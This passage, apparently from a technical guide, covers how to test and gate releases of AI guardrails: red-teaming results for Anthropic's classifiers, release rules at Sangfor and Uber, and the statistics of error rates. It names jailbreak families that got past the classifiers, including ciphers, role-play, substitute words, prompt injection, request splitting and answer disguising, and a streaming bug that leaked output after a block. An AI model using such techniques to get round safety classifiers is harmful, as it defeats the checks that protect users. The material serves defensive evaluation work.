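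No request counts as both a guardrail block and a model refusal, because when the guardrail blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and doesn't query the model. The researchers counted blocks by looking for that exact message, then used a language model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. They tested WildGuard in front of two openly available models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, using two ways of disguising text and 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise.

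| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guardrail's own share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all of the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in real use, since a guardrail that could read the plain request would already have defeated the disguise. It can occur in a test if the software passes the guardrail the wrong piece of text. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores the plain request next to the text that the attacker sends, without marking which is which. They found no published score that this mistake had inflated. An operator can avoid it by checking that the test gives the guardrail exactly the text it would receive in production.

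The researchers came up with this analysis after collecting their data, but they then registered predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations, so the general point is fairly well supported. The 41–45% figure comes from one guardrail, two small models and two disguises, so there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

The share of attacks that the guardrail itself blocks can still overstate its effect, because it acts first and blocks some requests that the model would have refused. As with benign prompts, the operator also has to run the same cases without the guardrail. For one disguise on InternVL3-8B, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 attacks, but the success rate fell only from 57% without it to 48% with it. Only about 9 of the 28 blocks seem to have stopped an attack that would otherwise have worked, though this estimate is rough because the model's answers can vary between runs.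 Across the four combinations of model and disguise, WildGuard reduced attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points.

A cautious main model can hide a guardrail's failure by refusing the harmful requests the guardrail lets through. When 100 harmful requests came as images, InternVL3-8B refused 91 behind a text-only guardrail and all 100 behind a guardrail that reads images. The text-only guardrail had blocked none of the requests, and the other had blocked 99. Pixtral-12B is much more willing to answer such requests, and 60% of the image attacks on it succeeded with no guardrail. The success rate was 59% and 61% behind the two text-only guardrails, and 2% behind the one that reads images.

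### When to test the guardrail alone

The approval test for a policy edit should run the guardrail alone, because the edit changes only the guardrail and the main model's refusals could hide a regression. The results also remain useful if the operator later replaces the main model, unless the guardrail is a probe that reads that model's activations. Testing an output guardrail this way requires stored answers with harmful material for it to catch.

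The timing of a block matters when the user sees an answer as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues, in their test on stored exchanges, counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged any part of the answer. They note that this may understate how many attacks succeed, because a user could have read the harmful part before the classifier reacted.

The operator has to test the whole system to learn how much harmful material reaches users, or to check an update that changes how the parts connect. In one case that a red-teamer reported to Sharma and colleagues, the output classifier flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let the user receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. At first, it looked as if the classifiers had failed completely. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards)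 and recommend end-to-end testing.

Requests can also bypass the guardrail entirely. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, which no test of the classifiers themselves could have revealed.

Testers can measure what each safeguard contributes by replaying the same attacks as safeguards are added one at a time. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of their red-teamers' prompts. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model not trained to refuse, 14% after that training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The 16% figure is low partly because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

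### What live red teaming adds

A fixed collection contains the same attacks on every run, while a human tester can change a failed attack and try again. Anthropic has put its Constitutional Classifiers through several rounds of human testing. The company's main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field.

For the first round, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for an attack that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described an attack that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of the traffic on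 Claude.ai, which is too much for any commercial product.

The later version described in the paper was far more usable than the prototype. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computing required by 23.7%. However, the evidence for its robustness came from the synthetic collection, because the red-teamers had attacked only the prototype.

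In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Over the next two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who passed at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours. The most successful attacks used ciphers, role-play, substitute words and prompt injection. The synthetic collection had also included ciphers, so a guardrail may still miss new attacks from a family that the grid covers.

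Breaking the demo was easier in some respects than carrying out a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target. A real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked, and the guardrail might be updated the next day.

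Anthropic continued testing after the demo. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a bounty that ended in May 2025, after which participants moved on to testing the classifiers for Claude Opus 4. Further testing found two types of attack that the original design handled badly. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and the other gets the model to disguise its answer. The original classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, so they could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together.

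The successor evaluates the answer in the context of the request. In its final form, a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs and call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

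| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
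| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities after about 1,736 hours of red teaming, but the counts are too small to rank the last three designs. At the third design's rate, red-teamers would have found one or two vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they found one. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions for the last two designs. The reduction in computation is much clearer than any gain in robustness over the second and third designs.

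The reported drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final design, an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original system in the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham's team tested its own implementation of the older design on production traffic, the refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The third design had a lower refusal rate than the final one.

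The third design also shows that results depend heavily on who is attacking. In 569,000 queries, no participant in the bounty program found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Attacks outside the collection

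A guardrail has full attack coverage if the tested version of its policy blocked every attack in the collection. This is good evidence that the guardrail will block those attacks if someone repeats them. But the collection is not a random sample of future attacks, so full coverage can't be used to estimate how often the guardrail will stop other attacks. Attackers will look for something it misses, and Swanda and colleagues know of no method that stops every novel attack.

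Red-team results are also hard to turn into a forecast. A rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries reflects the particular people, questions and rewards involved. A more determined group might find the next vulnerability much sooner, as the outside experts did.

When live testing finds attacks that the guardrail misses, adding them to the collection often lowers the coverage score. Suppose red-teamers give the travel company 100 new attacks and the guardrail blocks 40 of them. Its coverage drops from 95% (950 of 1,000) to 90% (990 of 1,100), although the guardrail has not changed. The company therefore has to rerun the active policy on the enlarged collection before comparing it with a candidate policy.

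## How do gates turn two error rates into a release decision?

The two tests give the operator a false-block rate and a miss rate for both the candidate policy and the active policy. When an edit improves one rate and worsens the other, the gate needs a rule for whether to accept the trade-off. The operator should write that rule down before running the tests, because it is easy to find one afterwards that lets a favoured candidate through.

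### Four gate designs

In the formulas below, *B* and *M* are the active policy's false-block rate and miss rate, and *B′* and *M′* are the candidate's.

The simplest gate sets a fixed limit on each rate:

*B′* ≤ *B*<sub>max</sub> and *M′* ≤ *M*<sub>max</sub>

Fixed limits on the two error rates keep the standard the same from one release to the next. But they don't compare the candidate with the active policy, so a candidate can pass while being worse on both rates or fail while being better on both. If the limit on misses is 6% and the active policy misses 9%, a candidate that misses 7% fails and the worse policy stays in force.

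Another design compares the candidate with the active policy and allows a small margin, ε, on each rate:

*B′* ≤ *B* + ε<sub>B</sub> and *M′* ≤ *M* + ε<sub>M</sub>

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study a rule of this kind for updates to diagnostic software. An update must not be much worse than the current version on either measure, which is similar to the standard in drug trials that test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The update must also be better on at least one measure, because otherwise an update that was slightly worse on both would pass.

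A third gate adds the two rates into a single score, with a weight on each, and asks whether the score has fallen:

*w*<sub>B</sub>*B′* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M′* < *w*<sub>B</sub>*B* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M*

Each weight is the harm done by one error multiplied by the share of traffic in which that error can occur. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a false block does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 500, then the weight for false blocks (*w*<sub>B</sub>) is 0.999 and the weight for misses (*w*<sub>M</sub>) is 0.5.

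The last design keeps the test pools apart and sets limits for each pool *k*:

*B′*<sub>k</sub> ≤ *B*<sub>max,k</sub> and *M′*<sub>k</sub> ≤ *M*<sub>max,k</sub>, for every pool *k*

A pool that contains only attacks has no false-block rate, so only the limit on misses applies to it. A good result in one pool can't make up for a bad result in another.

Suppose the travel company runs version 16 and drafts version 17. The new version lets customers send booking details to hotels and airlines and adds a ban on sending passport numbers. The company tests both versions on 5,000 legitimate requests and 1,000 attacks.

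| Test pool | Version 16 | Version 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 curated routine requests | 2 blocked | 12 blocked |
| 4,000 requests sampled from production | 58 blocked | 23 blocked |
| 1,000 known attacks | 50 allowed | 56 allowed |
| Overall false-block rate | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Overall miss rate | 5.0% | 5.6% |

The four gates, with plausible limits, give these verdicts:

| Gate | Requirement | Version 17's result | Verdict |
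| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limits | False blocks at most 1.5%, misses at most 6% | 0.7% and 5.6% | Pass |
| Margin against version 16 | False blocks up by at most 0.2 points, misses by at most 0.5 | Down 0.5, up 0.6 | Fail |
| Combined score, weights as above | Lower than version 16's 0.0370 | 0.0350 | Pass |
| Every pool | False blocks at most 0.5% (curated) and 1.5% (production), misses at most 6% | 1.2%, 0.6% and 5.6% | Fail |

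Version 17 fails the two gates for unrelated reasons. The margin gate rejects it for six extra misses, a difference small enough to be chance. The pool gate allows those misses but rejects the version because the passport rule blocks customers filling in ordinary check-in forms. The overall false-block rate does not show this fault because results improved on so many production requests at the same time.

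Version 17 passes on the combined score because, in a million requests, it would wrongly block 4,995 fewer and let six more attacks through. It would fail if the company considered one missed attack worse than about 830 false blocks. Few companies could say with confidence whether their own figure is 500 or 1,000, so a gate that relies on this score alone can approve or reject an update based on a guess.

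An operator can use several of these rules together. Limits for each pool, plus a margin against the active policy, make a sensible minimum. The combined score is useful for choosing between candidates that meet that minimum.

### Sangfor's rule

Sangfor has published its exact rule for releasing a retrained guardrail. It uses F1, a score that combines misses and false blocks:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

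F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocks that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful cases that the guardrail blocks). In the formula, TP is the number of correct blocks, FP the number of false blocks and FN the number of misses. Ming and colleagues multiply the result by 100. The formula does not count legitimate requests that the guardrail correctly allows.

After training a model against a new threat, Sangfor's system chooses between three actions:

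| Test result | Action |
| --- | --- |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new training data |
| Anything else | Repair the model with a stage of reinforcement learning |

The repair stage penalises misses more heavily than false blocks. A repaired model that still falls short goes back for new data.

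Ming and colleagues report six rounds in detail:

| Round | New threat | F1 before the round | F1 after it | F1 after round 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| 2 | False claims about territory | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| 5 | Role-play | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
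| 6 | Requests disguised as mathematics | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

Rounds 1 and 5 needed the repair stage, which raised their scores from 92.65 and 93.46 to the figures in the table. A round took 16 hours, or 24 with a repair, and required about two hours of staff time. The manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours.

Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice to close the other, an attack in a language with little training data, which then went to Sangfor's staff. The high closing rate is good evidence that the pipeline can quickly meet its own standard, but the amount of protection this provides depends on whether that standard is a good one.

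### What an F1 of 95 permits

A guardrail can pass a release gate that requires an F1 of 95% while blocking 10% of benign cases. For example, on a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign cases, a guardrail that catches every harmful case and blocks 100 benign ones has an F1 of 2,000 / 2,100, or 95.2%.

The rule is even looser when harmful cases outnumber benign ones, so the false-block rate it permits depends on how many cases of each kind the staff happened to collect. Sangfor's test set for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful cases and 56 benign ones. A guardrail that caught all 128 harmful cases could block 13 of the benign ones, or 23%, and still score 95. On the role-play set (1,260 harmful, 643 benign), it could block 132 benign cases, or 21%. On the mathematics set, which has more benign cases than harmful ones, it could block only about 9%.

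Ming and colleagues also use three sets of attacks reproduced from academic papers. These sets contain no benign cases, so a guardrail that blocked everything would score 100 on all of them.

The models that Sangfor released were much better than the rule required, with false-block rates of 1.5% on gambling and 1.7% on role-play. A less careful round could have come close to passing with a far worse rate. When the researchers deliberately reversed the way they sampled the gambling data, the resulting model blocked 8.0% of benign cases and still scored 94.0, one point short of passing.

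In Uber's results, a revised list of allowed intents scored an F1 of 95.8, and the same list with blocked intents added scored 95.0. Both would pass an F1 threshold of 95, although the second blocks more than twice as much legitimate work as the first.

Sangfor could close this gap by adding a separate limit on false blocks. Both rounds for which the paper gives a false-block rate would have passed a 2% limit.

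### How small losses add up

Sangfor's rule allows a 5-point drop from the latest version, so the permitted loss resets each round. If the classical Chinese score had dropped by 5 points in each of the five rounds after the first, every version would have passed that check, and the score would have ended at 71.65, below the 72.68 it had before Sangfor trained against the threat.

Nothing like this happened. The score moved from 96.65 to 96.11, 95.56 and 95.23, then recovered to 96.41 and ended at 96.24. On Sangfor's own test sets, no earlier threat lost more than 0.83 points in any round. The release rule was never needed to protect the old scores, probably because each round trains a fresh model on the data kept from all previous rounds, which always includes the old threats.

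The published rule also covers only earlier threats, not the six general benchmarks that Sangfor tracks. The largest drop on any of these was 4.0 points, on an OpenAI content-moderation set in the gambling round. The score had recovered most of that loss by round 6.

Feng and colleagues simulated a case where a gate has to protect against gradual decline. They measured each model by its sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false-block rate), with a margin of 5 points on both. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update looks acceptable compared with the previous model, but eight in a row leave both measures 5 points worse.

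A gate that compared each update only with the latest approved version consistently let this decline through. Drug researchers call the same effect bio-creep. A gate that compares updates only with the original version isn't a good remedy, because once the software has improved, later updates can lose all the gains and still match the original. In a simulation where the proposals improved and then fluctuated, that gate did about as badly as approving everything.

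Feng and colleagues' stricter gates controlled the decline by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. When proposals fluctuated, however, the gate that used only the latest version for comparison had the best average performance, because its statistical tests were easier to pass.

For a guardrail, the stricter rule amounts to measuring the margin from the best rate that any approved version has achieved:

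*M′* ≤ *M*<sub>best</sub> + ε<sub>M</sub>

The same rule applies to false blocks. Under this rule, Sangfor's classical Chinese score could not fall below 91.65 while 96.65 remained the best score. The operator has to keep old versions runnable because each one needs a new score whenever the test collection changes.

### Three pools and a reviewer at Uber

Uber requires a candidate policy to pass each of three pools of test cases separately. The golden pool contains curated cases with obvious right answers and sets a minimum standard that every update must meet. The adversarial pool contains prompt injections, jailbreaks and difficult borderline cases. The production pool is a sample of live traffic. Nobody consulted the cases in any of the pools when drafting the change.

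The candidate has to meet limits that Uber sets in advance on security, usefulness, reliability and speed. Pal and colleagues leave the acceptable error rates to each application, which is reasonable because wrongly blocking a restaurant booking does less harm than wrongly blocking a bank payment. No general rates are given, so outsiders can judge how the gate is structured but not how strict it is.

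Uber requires an independent review before every activation, even when a candidate meets the limits. A program may group past errors and propose edits based on them, but it can't change the labels on test cases, approve its own proposals or change the active policy.

A reviewer can notice patterns that the limits don't cover. If the travel company's limit for curated requests had been 1.5%, version 17 would have passed on that pool despite its 12 false blocks. A reviewer who read those 12 cases would have seen that they were all check-in forms. The reviewer sees only candidates that have already met the limits, so the review can stop a release but can't approve a candidate that failed them.

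Sangfor relies on people mainly at the start of a round, when the staff who confirm a threat also describe the line between harmful and benign. Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes the system harder to poison with misleading traffic. However, the same description guides both the training data and the checks on that data, so a test labelled from it would not reveal that the line is in the wrong place. Uber's PAGE benchmark has the same weakness. A reviewer at the end of the round could catch the mistake, but the review would slow the release.

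### Comparing candidates at equal false-block rates

A fair comparison of the candidate and current policies sets both to the same false-block rate and then measures how many attacks each misses. Otherwise, a candidate that only blocks more requests can appear better at recognising attacks.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains enough data to try this. The researchers, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, trained a guard that reads an agent's proposed tool calls and can stop those that break a written policy, such as a transfer above a set limit. They trained it for ten rounds against a model that generated attacks. The main test has 535 episodes in which the agent attempts something forbidden and 535 in which it takes only permitted actions.

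The guard's response to each call falls on a scale from Pass to Block. "Verify", in the middle, means the call needs a further check. In the main evaluation only Block stops a call, but Shang and colleagues also rescored the same responses as if Verify and anything stricter stopped it.

| Guard | What stops a call | Attacks that succeed | Permitted episodes blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Block only | 19.63% | 3.55% |
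| After ten rounds | Block only | 8.22% | 7.48% |
| Before training | Verify and above | 3.18% | 14.58% |
| After ten rounds | Verify and above | 2.99% | 12.52% |

The first two rows show 61 fewer successful attacks and 21 more blocked episodes. Shang and colleagues subtract the increase in blocking from the reduction in attacks, giving the two equal weight, and report a net gain of about 7.5 points. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, the same change would stop about 114 more attacks per million tasks and block about 39,000 more permitted tasks.

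The untrained guard could also have stopped more attacks by blocking more. If an operator applied the stricter rule to a random 36% of tasks and the ordinary rule to the rest, the untrained guard would block about 7.48% of permitted episodes, the same as the trained guard, and about 13.8% of attacks would succeed. At equal false-block rates, then, training reduced attack success from 13.8% to 8.2%, which is roughly half of the improvement between the first two rows. It may be less than half, because a better way of choosing which calls to stop could beat a random mixture.

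Training did help, since under the stricter rule the trained guard is slightly better on both measures. But the advantage of training against a growing list of attack strategies, also reported in the paper, disappears under that rule. Shang and colleagues trained a second guard against an attacker whose list never grew. When only Block stopped calls, 10.84% of attacks got past this fixed-list guard, compared with 8.22% for the growing-list guard. Under the stricter rule, both guards block 12.52% of permitted episodes, and the fixed-list guard misses one fewer attack. Most of the growing-list guard's apparent advantage came from calls that it marked Block and the fixed-list guard marked Verify.

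*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on guardrails for agents, explains why to compare whole curves. For a single decision made on given information, there is a lowest miss rate that any rule can achieve at each false-block rate. These lowest rates form a frontier, and changing a threshold only trades one error for the other. The paper recommends publishing the full ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the false-block rate at every threshold.

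An operator can often draw such a curve even for a guardrail that answers only "allow" or "block". Sangfor's classifier assigns a probability to its first output token, and the operator can vary the probability of "harmful" at which the guardrail blocks. A policy made of pattern rules may have no adjustable threshold, in which case the operator has to compare single points and accept some ambiguity.

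The comparison at equal rates shows whether the candidate is a better classifier. But the company will run it at one threshold, so both error rates must also stay within their limits at that threshold.

### Different limits for loosening and tightening

Loosening a policy mainly risks new misses, and tightening it mainly risks new false blocks. There is a good case for setting the limits according to which error is harder to undo. A wrongly blocked customer can usually try again or complain, but nobody can take back dangerous instructions once an attacker has them. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it started cautiously with its biology rules.

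For an edit that loosens the policy, the operator might allow no increase in misses for the gravest harms and a small increase for other harms, and add test cases close to the rule being relaxed. Version 15 of the travel company's policy passed most of its attack tests but failed on attacks close to the rule it had relaxed. For an edit that tightens the policy, the extra cases would be innocent requests that resemble the newly forbidden ones.

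Some changes, such as an update to the main model behind a guardrail, should make the guardrail neither stricter nor looser. For these, Shire and Kim use a two-sided limit, counting a guardrail as damaged if its false-block rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. If false blocks fall suddenly and nobody intended it, the guardrail may well have stopped reacting to attacks too. The same limit would be wrong for a deliberate loosening, where a large fall is the purpose of the edit, so the operator has to declare the purpose of a change before testing it.

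Separate limits for loosening and tightening edits also let losses build up. If each loosening edit may raise the miss rate by half a point and each tightening edit may raise the false-block rate by half a point, a policy that alternates between them can get worse on both, much as in Feng and colleagues' simulation. Both rates therefore have to stay within the allowed margin of the best approved version, whether an edit loosens or tightens the policy.

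### Emergency rules

When attackers are already exploiting a gap, even Sangfor's 16 hours is a long time to leave it open. An operator can then release a narrow blocking rule after a short test, provided that the rule has an expiry date and goes through the full gate before that date.

The short test can be safe if the emergency rule runs as a separate filter that can only add blocks. Such a rule can't let through anything that the active policy stops, so the full attack test can wait. The only harm the rule can do is block legitimate requests, so the test on those is still needed before release. It takes little time to run the rule over a recent sample of ordinary traffic and have a second person look at what it catches.

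This reasoning fails if someone adds the emergency rule to a plain-language policy that a classifier reads as a whole, because the new sentence may change how the classifier applies the others. Uber's classifier reads its blocked intents this way. Uber also keeps a central list of attack patterns that all its agents share. Adding an entry there updates every agent at once, which is very useful in an emergency, but a badly worded entry would also block legitimate requests to all of them.

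The expiry date limits the total damage:

extra false blocks = added false-block rate × legitimate requests per day × days in force

An emergency rule that wrongly blocks 0.5% of a million legitimate requests a day causes 5,000 false blocks a day. A company might well accept 15,000 false blocks over three days to stop a serious attack, but the total reaches 150,000 if nobody remembers to remove the rule for a month.

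The rule should expire automatically unless the full gate has approved it. It has to last somewhat longer than a full test and any retraining will take, or the hole will reopen before the work is finished. Three days would suit a pipeline as fast as Sangfor's. A company that needs two weeks to retrain its model could renew the rule every few days, with a named person signing each renewal after seeing how many legitimate requests the rule has blocked so far.

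When operators run the full test, they must compare the policy containing the emergency rule with the last policy that passed the gate. If they compare it with the policy in force at the time, the baseline already includes the emergency rule, so the rule's false blocks don't count as an increase.

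## How much test data does a gate need, and how often will it be wrong?

All four gate designs treat a measured error rate as the policy's real one, but the measured rate varies from sample to sample. For example, if a gate's limit is 1%, a candidate that would block 1.2% of legitimate requests in real use has about a 35% chance of blocking ten or fewer of 1,000 benign test cases and passing.

### What a sample can show about a 1% limit

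A stricter gate asks for evidence that the true rate is below the limit. The usual evidence is a 95% upper confidence bound, which is the true rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. If the candidate blocks none of *n* benign cases, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For 300 cases, *p* is 0.99%, so a clean run of 300 is just enough to support a 1% limit. As a rule of thumb, the bound after a clean run is 3/*n*.

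Five false blocks in 1,000 cases is a measured rate of 0.5%, half the limit. But the upper bound is about 1.05%, so the test hasn't shown that the true rate is within the limit. With four false blocks, the bound is about 0.9% and the candidate passes.

A gate that uses this bound approves a candidate at or above the limit no more than 5% of the time. If the test is small, it also rejects many sound candidates:

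| Benign cases | False blocks allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | over 99% |

Tighter limits need proportionally more data. A guardrail that checks every step of an agent's work may need a false-block rate of 0.1% or even 0.02%. Supporting those limits takes at least about 3,000 and 15,000 test cases, respectively, with no false blocks. The same arithmetic applies to misses. If a guardrail blocks all 50 attacks in one cell of the grid, its miss rate there could still be as high as 5.8%, and that bound covers only attacks similar to those in the collection.

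These figures assume that the cases are independent, which reworded cases are not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests for shifts in a model's behaviour by asking 30 questions in six wordings each, and treats the result as 30 independent units rather than 180. If an operator makes 300 benign cases by rewording 50 requests six ways, and the guardrail treats all six versions alike, the test has only 50 independent cases. A run with no failures then supports a limit of 5.8%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent cases would support.

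The remedy is to compute the error from groups of related cases, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out for language models. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, notes that the resulting errors can be more than three times as large as those that treat every case as independent. Uber's benchmark probably needs this adjustment. Its 36 false blocks in 1,004 benign messages would give a 95% interval of 2.6% to 4.9% if the messages were independent. But a language model wrote most of them as variants, and only 1,725 of the benchmark's 2,076 persona messages are distinct, so the real uncertainty is likely larger.

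### Comparing two policies on the same cases

A gate should test the candidate and the active policy on the same cases, because separate samples could give one of them easier requests.

Say both policies run on 2,000 benign cases. The active policy blocks 40 and the candidate blocks 52. The candidate newly blocks 18 cases and newly allows 6, a net rise of 12 cases, or 0.6 percentage points. McNemar's exact test ignores the 1,976 cases on which the policies agree. If the two were equally strict, each of the 24 disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is

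*p* = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.023

where C(24,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 24. A split this uneven would therefore be fairly surprising if nothing had changed. Had the same two block rates come from two separate samples of 2,000, the *p*-value would have been about 0.21, and the operator could easily have dismissed the rise as chance.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives comparable figures for a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different when the analysis ignores pairing, and by 8 when it uses pairing. Pairing probably helps more with a policy edit, because two versions of one policy agree on far more cases than two different models do. In the example above, it roughly halves the standard error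 (the typical size of the sampling error).

Pairing also saves labelling work. Cases that both policies block, or both allow, don't affect the difference between them, so the operator can have people re-read only the 24 disagreements.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

If a gate passes every candidate that shows no significant difference, a worse candidate is more likely to pass when the test is small. On 200 benign cases, a candidate might newly block three and newly allow one. That difference is not significant (*p* = 0.63), but the measured block rate rises by one percentage point, and the data are compatible with a rise of more than 2.5 points.

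To show that a candidate is no worse by more than a margin ε, the upper bound on the increase has to be below ε. With *b* newly blocked and *c* newly allowed cases among *n*, an approximate version of the rule is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* < ε

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. For the candidate with 18 new blocks and 6 new allowances, the left side is about 1.0 percentage point, so the candidate passes only if the operator decided beforehand to tolerate a larger rise.

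In a very large test, a candidate can also be significantly stricter but still within the allowed margin. If it newly blocks 1,250 of 200,000 cases and newly allows 1,150, the difference is significant (*p* is about 0.04). But its false-block rate has risen by only 0.05 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.09, well inside a margin of 0.2.

Small margins are expensive. If the candidate is really as good as the active policy, and the two disagree on a share *d* of cases, it has an 80% chance of passing when

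*n* ≈ 6.2 × *d* / ε²

With disagreement on 1.2% of cases, a gate needs about 3,000 cases for a margin of 0.5 points and more than 18,000 for a margin of 0.2 points.

A test of 1,000 attacks was too small to judge the travel company's version 17, which missed six more than version 16. Suppose it newly missed 16 attacks and newly caught 10. The *p*-value is then 0.33, so the company hasn't shown that version 17 is worse. The upper bound on the rise in missed attacks is 1.4 percentage points, so the company hasn't shown that version 17 is within the half-point margin either. The result is inconclusive. Kaplan's method makes this visible by fixing the bounds in advance and, when the test detects no change, reporting how large a change is still possible.

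A gate must count such a result as either a pass or a fail. For misses on the most serious harms, failing is the safer default, because the active policy stays in force and the operator can collect more attacks.

### Many checks in one gate

A gate that checks every pool and every attack family gives a sound candidate many chances to fail. If each check wrongly rejects one 5% of the time and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one wrong rejection in *k* checks is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty.

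One option, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each of twenty checks rejects only when its *p*-value is below 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a wrong rejection at 5% or less, but makes each check much worse at detecting a real regression. In a cell with only 50 attacks, a check might detect only a very large one.

Retesting failures on fresh cases can work better. When a check fails at the 5% level, the operator tests only that cell again, and the candidate fails only if the cell fails both tests. A sound candidate then fails a given check 0.25% of the time, the same as under Bonferroni, and the operator needs extra cases only for cells that failed the first test. If each test has a 90% chance of detecting a real regression, both tests detect it 81% of the time.

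The correction isn't needed for a gate that requires positive proof in every pool. A bad candidate still has to pass the check in the pool where it is bad, and adding other checks doesn't make that easier. But each added check makes a good candidate more likely to be rejected. If a candidate has an independent 90% chance of passing in each of ten pools, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. An operator might therefore require proof only in a few large pools and use the smaller cells as alarms.

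### Verdicts that change from run to run

Many classifiers built on language models sometimes give different answers to the same input. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before deciding. When the guardrail redid that reasoning five times, 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. On 2,000 benign cases, even that low rate would produce about 50 disagreements between two runs of the same policy, twice as many as there were between the candidate and active policies in the McNemar example.

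McNemar's test remains valid with this noise, because random changes go both ways equally often, but the noise makes real differences harder to detect. If the noise added 50 disagreements to the earlier example, split evenly, the result would be 43 to 31. The net rise would still be 12 cases, but the *p*-value would go from 0.02 to 0.20.

Whole systems vary more. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of several temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is). At temperature zero, where the output should be identical every time, the judged decision still changed for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature one, it changed for 12.6% to 23.6%. Some of these changes came from the model that judged the answers, not the model under test. Zhang and colleagues' guardrail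 data included ten accidental reruns with the same requests and settings. In each, 0% to 28% of verdicts flipped, and the attack success rate moved by up to 7 points, with a median of 2.

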